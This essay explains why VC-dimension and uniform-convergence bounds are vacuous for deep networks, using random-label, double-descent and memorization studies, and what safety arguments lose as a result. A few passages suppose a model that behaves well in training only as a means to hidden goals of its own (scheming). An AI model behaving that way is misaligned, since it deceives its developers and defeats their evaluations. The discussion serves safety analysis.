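# Why classical capacity theory fails for deep networks, and what safety arguments lose

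## What capacity theory promises and how its bounds are derived

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a model that fits a sample of data will also do well on new data. The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out its classical answer in the 1960s. The answer depends on capacity, which is how flexibly the set of models available to a learner can fit arbitrary labels. A good fit to the sample is strong evidence of good performance on new data when that set is inflexible relative to the amount of data, but very weak evidence when the set can fit any labels at all.

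Deep neural networks, the models behind most current AI systems, are hard to reconcile with this answer because they can fit pure noise and yet generalize well on real data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical bounds become vacuous for such networks, meaning that they remain true but are too weak to be informative. This matters for AI safety because several safety arguments rely on capacity or on one of the ideas that researchers have proposed to replace it. Judging those arguments requires knowing what the classical theory proved and under which assumptions.

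### Training error, true error and the gap between them

The simplest setting is a yes-or-no classification task. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of predicting whether a papaya will taste good from its colour and softness. The learner is given m papayas that have already been tasted and must return a rule, or model, that labels any papaya. The model's training error is the share of those m training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two.

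The learner can compute the training error but not the true error, since nobody knows the full distribution of papayas. Practitioners therefore hold back some labelled examples from training as test data and use the error on them to estimate the true error.

All of this assumes that every example, whether in training, testing or later use, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Such examples are called independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d." Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but they don't examine it further because the puzzle about deep networks arises even where it holds. The assumption is harder to leave unexamined in a safety argument, because a deployed system receives whatever its users send, which may not follow the training distribution.

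The learner picks its model from a limited set called the hypothesis class, written H, which contains every model the learning procedure could return. For the papayas, H might contain every rectangle in the plane of colour and softness, with the fruit inside labelled tasty. For a neural network, H contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. Capacity is a property of H as a whole, not of a single trained network.

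### One model, chosen before the data arrive

Suppose that someone picks a model before seeing any examples. Each example then behaves like the toss of a biased coin, which lands on "error" with a probability equal to the model's true error, and the measured error is the average over m tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average strays from its expected value. The chance of a gap larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that one is willing to run, and solving for ε gives

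ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the result is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. Halving that margin requires four times as many examples.

The formula does not depend on the size or type of the model. It holds for a rectangle and for a network with a trillion weights, as long as the examples played no part in choosing the model. Test data meet this condition if the developers kept them aside. The failures described below do not affect this modest guarantee.

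Hoeffding's inequality requires a model chosen independently of the data, but a learner uses the training data to choose its model. With ten training examples and 1,024 models that each assign labels by coin toss, any one model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so the probability that at least one does is about 63%. When one does, a learner that searches for the best fit returns a model with a training error of zero and a true error of one half. The inequality holds for each of the 1,024 models separately, but it does not apply to the one selected for its fit to the data.

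### Every model in a finite class at once

The remedy is a stronger guarantee, called uniform convergence, that training error is close to true error for every model in H simultaneously. The guarantee then holds for whichever model the learner picks, regardless of how it picks.

For a finite class the proof needs one more ingredient, the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Here there is one bad event for each model, namely that its gap exceeds ε. Hoeffding's inequality caps each of these probabilities at 2·exp(−2mε²), so the probability that any model in the class has a gap above ε is at most |H| times as much, where |H| is the number of models. Solving for ε as before gives

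ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

Searching the class adds the term ln|H| to the formula, and a logarithm grows slowly. With 10,000 examples, a class of a thousand models raises the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points, and a class of a million raises it to 3.0. The same calculation applies when developers repeatedly use a test set to choose among candidate models, because the chosen model then depends on the test data too.

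Uniform convergence also justifies choosing the model with the lowest training error. Suppose every model's training error is within ε/2 of its true error. Then the chosen model's true error is at most ε/2 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best model in the class, meaning the one with the lowest true error, and the best model's training error is at most ε/2 above its true error. The chosen model's true error is therefore within ε of the lowest in the class, though it may still be high if every model in the class is bad.

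Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets ln|H| as a description length, because it equals, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to identify one member of the class. A hypothesis with a short description is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. The compression bounds for trained networks use the same idea.

### Infinite classes: shattering and VC dimension

Most useful classes are infinite. There are infinitely many rectangles and straight lines, for example, so ln|H| is infinite and the last formula gives no useful bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, avoided this problem by counting label patterns instead of models. On any set of m points, two lines that split the points the same way are interchangeable, and there are only finitely many splits.

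A class shatters a set of m points if it can produce all 2^m patterns of labels on them. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Finding one shattered set of m points proves that the dimension is at least m, but proving that it is less than m requires showing that the class shatters no set of m points.

For example, straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, because for each of the eight ways to label the corners positive or negative, some line separates the positives from the negatives. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can separate that point from the rest. The VC dimension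 of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and that of flat separating surfaces in d dimensions is d + 1. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval can contain the two outer points of three without the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4.

As the number of points grows past a class's VC dimension, the class can soon produce only a small fraction of the possible patterns. The maximum number of patterns a class can produce on m points either equals 2^m for every m or grows no faster than a fixed power of m. For example, lines in the plane can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns on 100 points.

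To turn this count into a guarantee, Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If some model's training error is far from its true error, there is at least an even chance that it is also far from that model's error on the second sample, so it is enough to compare the two samples. On their 2m points, the class produces only finitely many patterns. Because all the examples come from one distribution, shuffling them between the two halves changes no probabilities. For any single pattern, a random shuffle rarely puts many more errors in one half than in the other. A union bound over the patterns then shows that the probability that any model in the class has a gap above ε between its training and true error is at most 4·G(2m)·exp(−ε²m/8), where G(2m) is the maximum number of patterns on 2m points.

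For lines in the plane, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this inequality gives a margin of about 16 percentage points. The margin for a single model is only 1.4 points, but this one holds for infinitely many models at once, and it still shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. Later proofs tightened it by improving the constants.

In many of these examples the VC dimension roughly tracks the number of adjustable parameters, but a model with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. An example is the model that outputs 1 where sin(ax) is positive and 0 elsewhere, with the frequency a as its parameter. Suppose three points between 0 and 1 have the binary digits 0.00001111, 0.00110011 and 0.01010101, each followed by a final 1. The first eight columns of digits after the binary point contain all eight patterns of three bits. When a equals 2^k·π, the sine is positive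 at exactly those points whose k-th digit is 0, so choosing a frequency selects a column, and the model can produce every labelling of the three points. The same construction works for any number of points with longer strings of digits.

The trick depends on unlimited precision. A computer that stores a in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 such curves, and a class of that size cannot shatter more than 64 points. Capacity can also be far below the limit set by the number of models. For example, the class of cut-offs on the whole numbers from 1 to k has k distinct members, but its VC dimension is 1 however large k is.

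### The fundamental theorem and its scope

For yes-or-no classification, these pieces combine into the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it, these conditions are equivalent: the class has finite VC dimension; it has the uniform convergence property, with one sample size that works for every distribution; and a learner that minimizes training error over the class reliably gets close to the best model in it. The theorem also bounds the number of examples required, above and below, by constant multiples of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension.

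Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their results in 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected the VC dimension to computer scientist Leslie Valiant's formal definition of learnability. They showed that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning without assumptions about the distribution.

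To see why finite capacity is necessary, suppose that a class shatters some set of 2m points and the learner sees only m examples from it. Whatever labels the learner sees, the class contains models that fit them and label the unseen points in every possible way. An adversary can therefore choose the true labels so that the learner guesses badly. The precise result, a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, is that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which some model in the class has zero error, but the algorithm returns a model with error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

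The words "there is a distribution" matter because finite capacity is necessary only for a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a complex class may work well on a restricted collection of distributions that happen to suit it. Alongside its distribution-free condition, the 1971 paper also gave a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence under one given distribution, which is that the expected logarithm of the number of label patterns, divided by m, must tend to zero. A class of infinite VC dimension can meet this second condition. If only ten different inputs ever occur, no class can produce more than 1,024 patterns, so even the sine curves meet it. Kulkarni (1989) reports a parallel result by Benedek and Itai that a class needs finite metric entropy to be learnable under a fixed distribution. This means that for any desired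 accuracy, some finite collection of models comes close to every member of the class.

So when a high-capacity learner succeeds on real images or text, it contradicts no theorem. Capacity theory gives no guarantee in this case, and the success needs another explanation, presumably one that involves the data or how the learner chooses among models that fit it.

### The U-shaped curve and a network outside its range

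In practice, people used the theory mainly to decide how large a class to choose. The true error of a trained model is the sum of two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and it falls as the class grows because a larger class is more likely to contain a good model. Estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a model based on a finite sample, and the bounds above allow it to rise with capacity. For example, a straight line may be too simple to separate good papayas from bad, while a polynomial of very high degree can fit every oddity in the sample. Plotting the total error against capacity gives the classical U-shaped curve, in which error falls while the class is too simple, reaches a minimum, and rises as the learner begins to fit noise. Students were long taught to choose the capacity at that minimum.

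The theorem supports the right-hand side of that curve only as a worst case. It bounds how large estimation error could become on an unfavourable distribution. The expectation that error would actually rise came from intuition and experience with smaller models.

The finite-class formula gives a vacuous bound even for a neural network of modest size. If the network has a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^32,000,000 members, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap is √(22,200,000/100,000), or about 15. Error rates run from 0 to 1, so the gap is below 15 for any model, even one that gets every answer wrong. Reducing the bound to 1, which is still vacuous, takes 11 million examples, and reducing it to five percentage points takes more than four billion.

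More refined bounds are still vacuous here. If the class contains a perfect model and the learner reaches zero training error, the bound becomes (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, which is normally much tighter but here comes to 444. Using VC dimension instead of the raw count helps somewhat. According to *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7* (van Erven, 2026), the VC dimension of networks built from rectified linear units, the most common kind of artificial neuron, grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, and for sigmoid units it grows with the square of that number. With a VC dimension d of one million, √(d/m) is still about 4.5 before any constants.

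A better proof would not remove this weakness. If the network's VC dimension is anywhere near its parameter count, the network can shatter sets much larger than 100,000 points. The no-free-lunch result then applies to a learner with 50,000 examples, and no better guarantee can hold for every distribution. Experiments in which networks memorize random labels confirm that ordinary training can reach this flexibility. Van Erven points out that in theory a learner needs many more examples than parameters, but in practice it often has far fewer.

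### Four claims a safety argument may want

Someone arguing that an AI system is safe may want to establish any of four claims. The first is that the system makes few errors on average, on inputs like those it was trained and tested on. The second is that it causes no disaster on rare inputs. The third is that it keeps behaving well under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training and testing. The fourth concerns what the system is trying to achieve, if anything, and whether its good behaviour would outlast a change in its incentives. Capacity theory addresses only the first claim, and this would be true even if its bounds for deep networks were tight.

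A low true error can hide consistent failure on rare inputs because true error is an average. A model with a true error of half a percent may make mistakes at random, or it may fail every time on one kind of request that makes up half a percent of the traffic. Counting a disastrous error as, say, a thousand ordinary ones would give it more weight in the average, but the bound would then need far more data. Hoeffding's margin scales with the range of the loss, so the margin of 1.4 percentage points from 10,000 examples would become a thousand times as wide, and restoring it would take a million times as much data, or ten billion examples.

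Distribution shift violates the theorems' assumption that the training error and the true error refer to a single distribution. Inputs with zero probability under that distribution affect neither error, so a model could do anything on them without changing its true error. Zhao also lists distribution shift and adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors, among the things these bounds don't address.

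Capacity theory has no quantity that refers to a model's goals. Training error and true error depend only on which outputs a model gives to which inputs. Two networks could give the same answers across the whole distribution, one because it has the aims its developers intended, the other because good answers during training serve some further aim of its own. Both would have the same training error and true error, so no bound on the gap between those errors, however tight, could distinguish the networks.

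## Networks that memorise random labels and still generalise

A network with a million weights can represent an enormous number of functions, but this does not show that training can find them. If training reached only a few simple functions, the network would behave like a learner with a small hypothesis class, and classical theory might still explain why it generalises. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by training standard image classifiers on random labels.

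There was already a hint that network size was the wrong thing to look at. Sterkenburg and colleagues point to experiments reported in 2015 by Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro, who trained networks of increasing size on handwritten digits and small photographs. Test error kept falling after the networks were large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

### Training on meaningless labels

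Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a class drawn at random, then trained with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The networks were small versions of the well-known image-recognition designs Inception and AlexNet, as well as plain multilayer perceptrons with one or three hidden layers of 512 units.

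The table gives results for five networks trained without explicit regularization, meaning the usual methods for discouraging overfitting. All five reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
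| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Surprisingly, the networks memorised 50,000 random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than it did with the real labels. Test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, because random labels have no pattern to learn.

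Inception also fitted images of random noise, and began to converge sooner than it did with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images differ more from one another than photographs of cats do, so it is easier to give them different labels. When they randomized only some of the labels, the network still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The network was evidently learning what it could from the correct labels while memorizing the random ones.

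The result was nearly as strong on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

Regularization does not explain why the same networks do well on real labels, because much of their generalization remains without it. With random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the small Inception network scored 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test images, against 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, removing all regularization lowered accuracy much more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, though random guessing would score only 0.1%. Regularization also often failed to prevent memorization. With weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. However, AlexNet with weight decay could not fit random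 labels on CIFAR-10.

The three-layer perceptron and Inception in the table have similar numbers of weights, and both can memorize the entire training set. Yet Inception classifies 86% of new images correctly, compared with 52% for the perceptron. The ability to fit arbitrary labels doesn't explain this gap, which is another difficulty for capacity theory.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide, then places one rectified linear unit, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, just before each point. Each unit's weight is then set in order along the line, which corrects the output at that unit's point without changing it at earlier points. For 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this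 takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, so the experiments were needed to show that ordinary training finds such weights in practical networks.

### Why a smaller effective class does not rescue the theory

One defence of the classical account is to measure a network's effective capacity, which counts only the models that training can reach, instead of every model the network could represent. If this class of reachable models were small, uniform convergence over it would keep training error close to true error.

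Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random labels refute this reply. If training could reach only a small class of models, uniform convergence would keep training error close to true error whatever the labels were. With random labels the true error must be about 90%, so the training error would also have to be close to 90%, but it was about zero. Training can therefore reach models with a generalization gap of about 90 percentage points, so the class of reachable models is not small in the sense uniform convergence requires.

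The experiment also closes off an escape through the inputs. VC dimension concerns the worst possible set of points, and natural photographs might have been a much easier case. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure, uses the actual inputs:

R = average over random signs σ of [ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Here each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, also +1 or −1. R is close to zero if the model class can barely do better than chance at matching random signs, and it equals 1 if the class can always match them perfectly. The random-label experiment measures R almost directly on real photographs, with ten labels instead of two. Since the networks fitted nearly all the random labels, R must be close to 1, and the resulting bound is vacuous.

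Uniform stability also fails to explain generalisation. It measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model, in the worst case over all data. It therefore has the same value for true and random labels, even though the gap between training and test error is small for true labels and large for random ones.

The experiment leaves open the possibility of using a class that depends on the labels too. The models that training returns on *real* labels may form a small, well-behaved set, even though training can produce models far outside it when the labels are random. Sterkenburg and colleagues also report the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin's remark that the experiment does not rule out bounds that use properties of the trained model, such as how confidently it separates the classes.

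Held-out test data still provides a guarantee for a network of any size, so a developer who had accidentally trained on random labels would find out at once. But good performance on new inputs can no longer be inferred from good training performance and limited capacity. The experiment has no direct bearing on goals, but the contrast between what training could produce and what it usually produces has become a disputed analogy for scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as a means to other goals.

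### When every model is good and the bound still fails

After 2016, many researchers tried to derive bounds for the models that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) actually returns. They typically replaced the number of weights with a measure of the weights' size or distance from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a problem with these bounds that was separate from their large numerical values.

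In one experiment, a five-layer network was trained on handwritten digits, with training sets of different sizes and a weight update after each example. Test error fell roughly in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the training set size. Two prominent bounds on generalization error rose at least as fast as m^(0.68), because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. The problem was less severe with larger batches, but a bound that rises while test error falls does not fully explain why the network generalizes.

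Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any uniform bound could succeed, even one that considered only the models that training produces on the distribution of interest. Their main example is a linear classifier simple enough to analyse by hand.

Each input has two parts. The signal part has a few dimensions and equals 2yu, where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, with m the number of training examples. The noise part is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32, and has D dimensions, where D is much larger than m. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes a gradient step of size 1 for each example. Its signal weights become 2mu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

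On a new input, the signal contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y, which always has the correct sign. The new noise vector is unrelated to the stored ones, so it is nearly at right angles to their sum and adds little. With 1,000 examples and a million noise dimensions, its contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier gets about four inputs in 100,000 wrong.

On a training example, the noise contributes about 32y because the weights contain that example's noise vector, and the total is 36y. If we reverse the sign of the noise but keep the signal and the label the same, the total becomes 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets the example wrong. It gets every example in the noise-flipped training set wrong, but makes almost no errors on ordinary test data.

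Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped training set is exactly as probable as the original. Uniform convergence therefore fails, because it requires error on the sample to match true error for every model in the class and every sample except a small fraction δ.

Suppose that δ, the share of data sets that may be excluded, is at most a quarter. Each data set has a flipped partner, so excluding a quarter of them breaks up at most half of the pairs. At least one intact pair therefore remains in which the model trained on the original data set behaves as described, with a true error below some small ε but an error of 1 on the flipped partner. Any uniform bound on the gap between these errors must then be at least 1 − ε. This holds even though every model under consideration has a true error below ε, so removing bad models from the class cannot lower the bound.

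A learner's training error is always measured on the data that produced the model. The difficulty is that uniform convergence also covers that model's error on every other admissible data set, including one chosen so that the model does badly on it.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network. They placed two classes on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on 4,000 to 65,000 points. Test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were 60,000 of them. This part of their argument rests on an experiment rather than a proof. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the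 training data.

For safety arguments, the irregularities may matter more than the failed bound. They have almost no effect on average error, because a random test input is very unlikely to land in one. But someone who knew the training data could write down thousands of inputs on which the model fails, even if the distribution hasn't changed and the labels are correct.

### Two defences of uniform convergence

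Nagarajan and Kolter noted that deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier leaves a simple model with a good bound, but objected that this explains only the simplified model's success. In 2020 Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy turned the idea into a general method in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They split the trained model's true error into the true error of a surrogate, a related model that may fit the training data less closely, and the difference between the two errors. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's error, and a separate argument bounds the difference. They applied this method to an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's and obtained a useful bound where applying uniform convergence directly gives none.

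In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), Frederic Koehler, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro required the bound to hold only for models that fit the given training data perfectly. This rules out the damaging pair in the linear example, since the model trained on the original data does not fit the flipped data. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they proved bounds of this kind that are tight enough to show when a model can fit noisy data and still predict nearly as well as possible.

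Both replies are valid under their own assumptions, and they show that the 2019 result rules out only applying the standard two-sided version of uniform convergence directly to the trained model. But each reply needs extra knowledge about the problem. One needs a suitable surrogate and a reason to think it is close to the real model, and the other needs the models to be linear and the data Gaussian. Nobody has that knowledge for a large network trained on text, so these results are better evidence about the mathematics than about any deployed system. Nagarajan and Kolter also left open whether explicit regularization such as weight decay would restore uniform convergence.

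### The search for a measure that tracks test error

Zhang and colleagues found that the size of a model's weights, like their number, can fail to predict generalization, at least in a simpler kind of model than a deep network. Among all solutions that fitted a set of handwritten digits perfectly, they took the one with the smallest weights. Preprocessing the images raised the norm of that solution, a measure of the weights' overall size, from about 220 to 390, but halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

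In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues made the first large comparison of measures proposed to predict generalization. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and checked whether over 40 measures ranked the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some were negatively correlated with the gap. Measures of sharpness, which reflect how much one can disturb the weights before training error rises, did best.

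A measure that ranks networks well on average can still fail for particular changes in training settings. For example, it might correctly predict the effect of changing a network's depth but not its width. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) judged each measure by the change on which it performed worst, and no measure did better than chance.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum, Jonathan Shafer and Thomas Weinberger proved that no generalization bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight when the model is overparameterized. A uniformly tight bound stays close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Overparameterized roughly means that there is too little data for any algorithm to learn every problem under consideration.

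As in the random-label experiment, a perfect fit to the training data does not show whether a model generalises. The model might be right everywhere, or it might be right on the training examples and guessing elsewhere. A generalisation bound computed only from the model and the data has the same value in both cases, so it must be far off in at least one. Even if the bound can also depend on the learning algorithm, it cannot be tight on all distributions when the algorithm learns well on some of them.

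Tight bounds may still be possible for particular combinations of algorithm and data, but they need an assumption about which problems the algorithm will face. A safety argument needs the same kind of assumption if it is meant to certify low average error from the weights and the training set alone.

### How many bits a network can store

Researchers have begun to measure the capacity of language models directly, in bits. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits the trained model saved in describing the data.

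As the amount of data increased, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, since a better-trained model might store more.

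Other experiments give different estimates of capacity. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could perfectly recall a set of random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger sets, close to an earlier estimate of 2 by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only 0.78 bits per parameter for one family of transformers trained on random labels.

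Training settings also affect measured capacity. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the network's vocabulary table had to grow faster than the number of facts. With more thorough tuning, it could grow far more slowly. Measured capacity is therefore effective capacity, which depends on both the network and its training, so no single constant applies to every model.

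Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each weight of the small Inception network. If that network can store about as much per weight as the estimates for transformers suggest, memorizing the CIFAR-10 labels used only a small part of its capacity. For a network with a million weights, the finite-class bound would still be vacuous at 3.6 bits per weight instead of 32, since it would fall only from 15 to 5.

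Large language models, by contrast, see far more data during their main training than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. It cannot have memorised more than a small fraction of its data, so memorisation cannot account for its performance across the whole training set.

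The finite-class formula gives an informative bound here only if tokens are treated as independent examples. With 32 bits per weight and 15 trillion tokens, it would then bound the gap in next-token error at about 0.08. But neighbouring tokens are far from independent. If each thousand-token document counts as one example instead, the bound is 2.4, which is vacuous again because the gap cannot exceed 1.

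The same model has spare capacity again when developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of desired behaviour. A hundred thousand examples of a thousand tokens each, at a generous ten bits per token, would fill about 3% of the estimated capacity. The model could perform perfectly on such a set by learning the intended rule or by memorising much of the set. Developers can distinguish the two only by testing the model on new examples, and only for the kinds of input those examples cover.

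### Learning a rule and storing its exceptions

Networks often need to both memorise and generalise. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but a speaker must also remember that "go" becomes "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová constructed a version of this problem that they could solve mathematically.

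In this model, a fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follows a linear rule, and the remaining fraction ε is random. The random labels represent facts that can only be memorised. Nothing in the training data marks which labels are random. To succeed, the learner must apply the rule to new inputs and also return the training label for each fact. The facts differ from label noise only in that the evaluation tests whether the learner recalls them.

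A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and recall the facts well. Weak regularization lets it recall more facts but distorts the rule, while strong regularization makes it fail to recall the facts. No intermediate setting makes both errors reasonably low, which is the trade-off the classical picture would suggest.

Farné and colleagues then analysed kernel methods, which behave like networks with an infinitely wide layer of fixed random features. Two numbers describe how such a method divides its capacity. One measures the linear part of its features, which can align with the rule, and the other the nonlinear remainder, which can store exceptions. If the nonlinear part is nonzero, the method can recall every fact as regularization shrinks towards zero.

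How much memorising the facts impairs learning the rule depends on the ratio of the kernel's linear and nonlinear parts. For squared-error loss, Farné and colleagues derived the ratio at which the method recalls every fact and also applies the rule as accurately as any kernel with that loss can. When a tenth of the labels are facts, the two parts need to be about equal. If the nonlinear part is too small, the method fails to recall some facts at the setting that is best for learning the rule, while if it is too large, the method recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

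Memorizing the random labels adds little error here, but kernel methods still fall short of the best possible performance. With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension and a tenth of the labels random, the best possible error on the rule is 20.1%, and the best squared-error method reaches 20.8%. The gap becomes more serious with more data, because the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/m, while the error of these kernel methods falls only as 1/√m. It is not known whether any network can achieve the faster rate while memorizing the random labels.

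Farné and colleagues found similar results with photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts to memorize were random labels on images of cars. Kernel methods showed the same kind of trade-off between memorizing and generalizing as in the theory, though the exact quantities differed. Deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided the trade-off, recalling the random labels while generalizing better, but the theory does not yet cover how they do so.

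In the model, a network with room to memorize need not generalize badly, because it can store the exceptions in a part of its representation that hardly affects anything else. This is more reassuring about average error than about rare inputs. In high dimensions, a new random input is almost unrelated to any stored example, so we can learn very little from the error on new inputs about which exceptions the network has stored or what it will do when it encounters one.

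## Double descent: test error that falls again as models grow

A network with spare capacity can memorize exceptions with little harm to its other predictions, but one with barely enough capacity to fit its training data tends to do much worse on new data. So as models grow, test error often falls, rises to a peak around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Researchers call this size the interpolation threshold and the overall pattern double descent.

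In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent and presented it as an extension of the classical U-shaped curve. The peak was already known, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work going back to 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the peak because regularization and early stopping (ending training once error on held-out data stops improving) hide it.

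### Crossing the threshold by size, training time and data

Belkin and colleagues began with random Fourier features, which amount to a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. They fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error followed the classical U-shaped curve up to a peak at 10,000 features, one per training example, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U.

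An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, gave a similar curve. Its threshold was about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units, because the network has to match ten outputs for each digit. Below the threshold, the researchers started each larger network from the weights of a smaller one. The curve was noisier without this step, but double descent was still visible.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the effect in more modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18 (a standard image-recognition network), a five-layer convolutional network, and transformers trained to translate. In many runs they added label noise by replacing a share of the training labels with random wrong ones.

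On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, ResNet18's test error levelled off around the threshold, but with label noise it rose to a clear peak. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it peaked even without added noise. Error on adversarial inputs also peaked without added noise when the researchers trained networks to resist them, so near the threshold a larger network can be easier to attack than a smaller one.

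Test error can also rise and then fall again within a single training run. A large ResNet18 trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels first improved on test images, then got worse as it came close to fitting the training set, and then improved again. For medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best. Small networks improved throughout.

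More training data normally reduces test error, but with double descent it can increase it. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so adding data moves the peak in test error to larger model sizes, and a model that was past the peak can end up on it. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 sentence pairs instead of 4,000 made the test loss worse.

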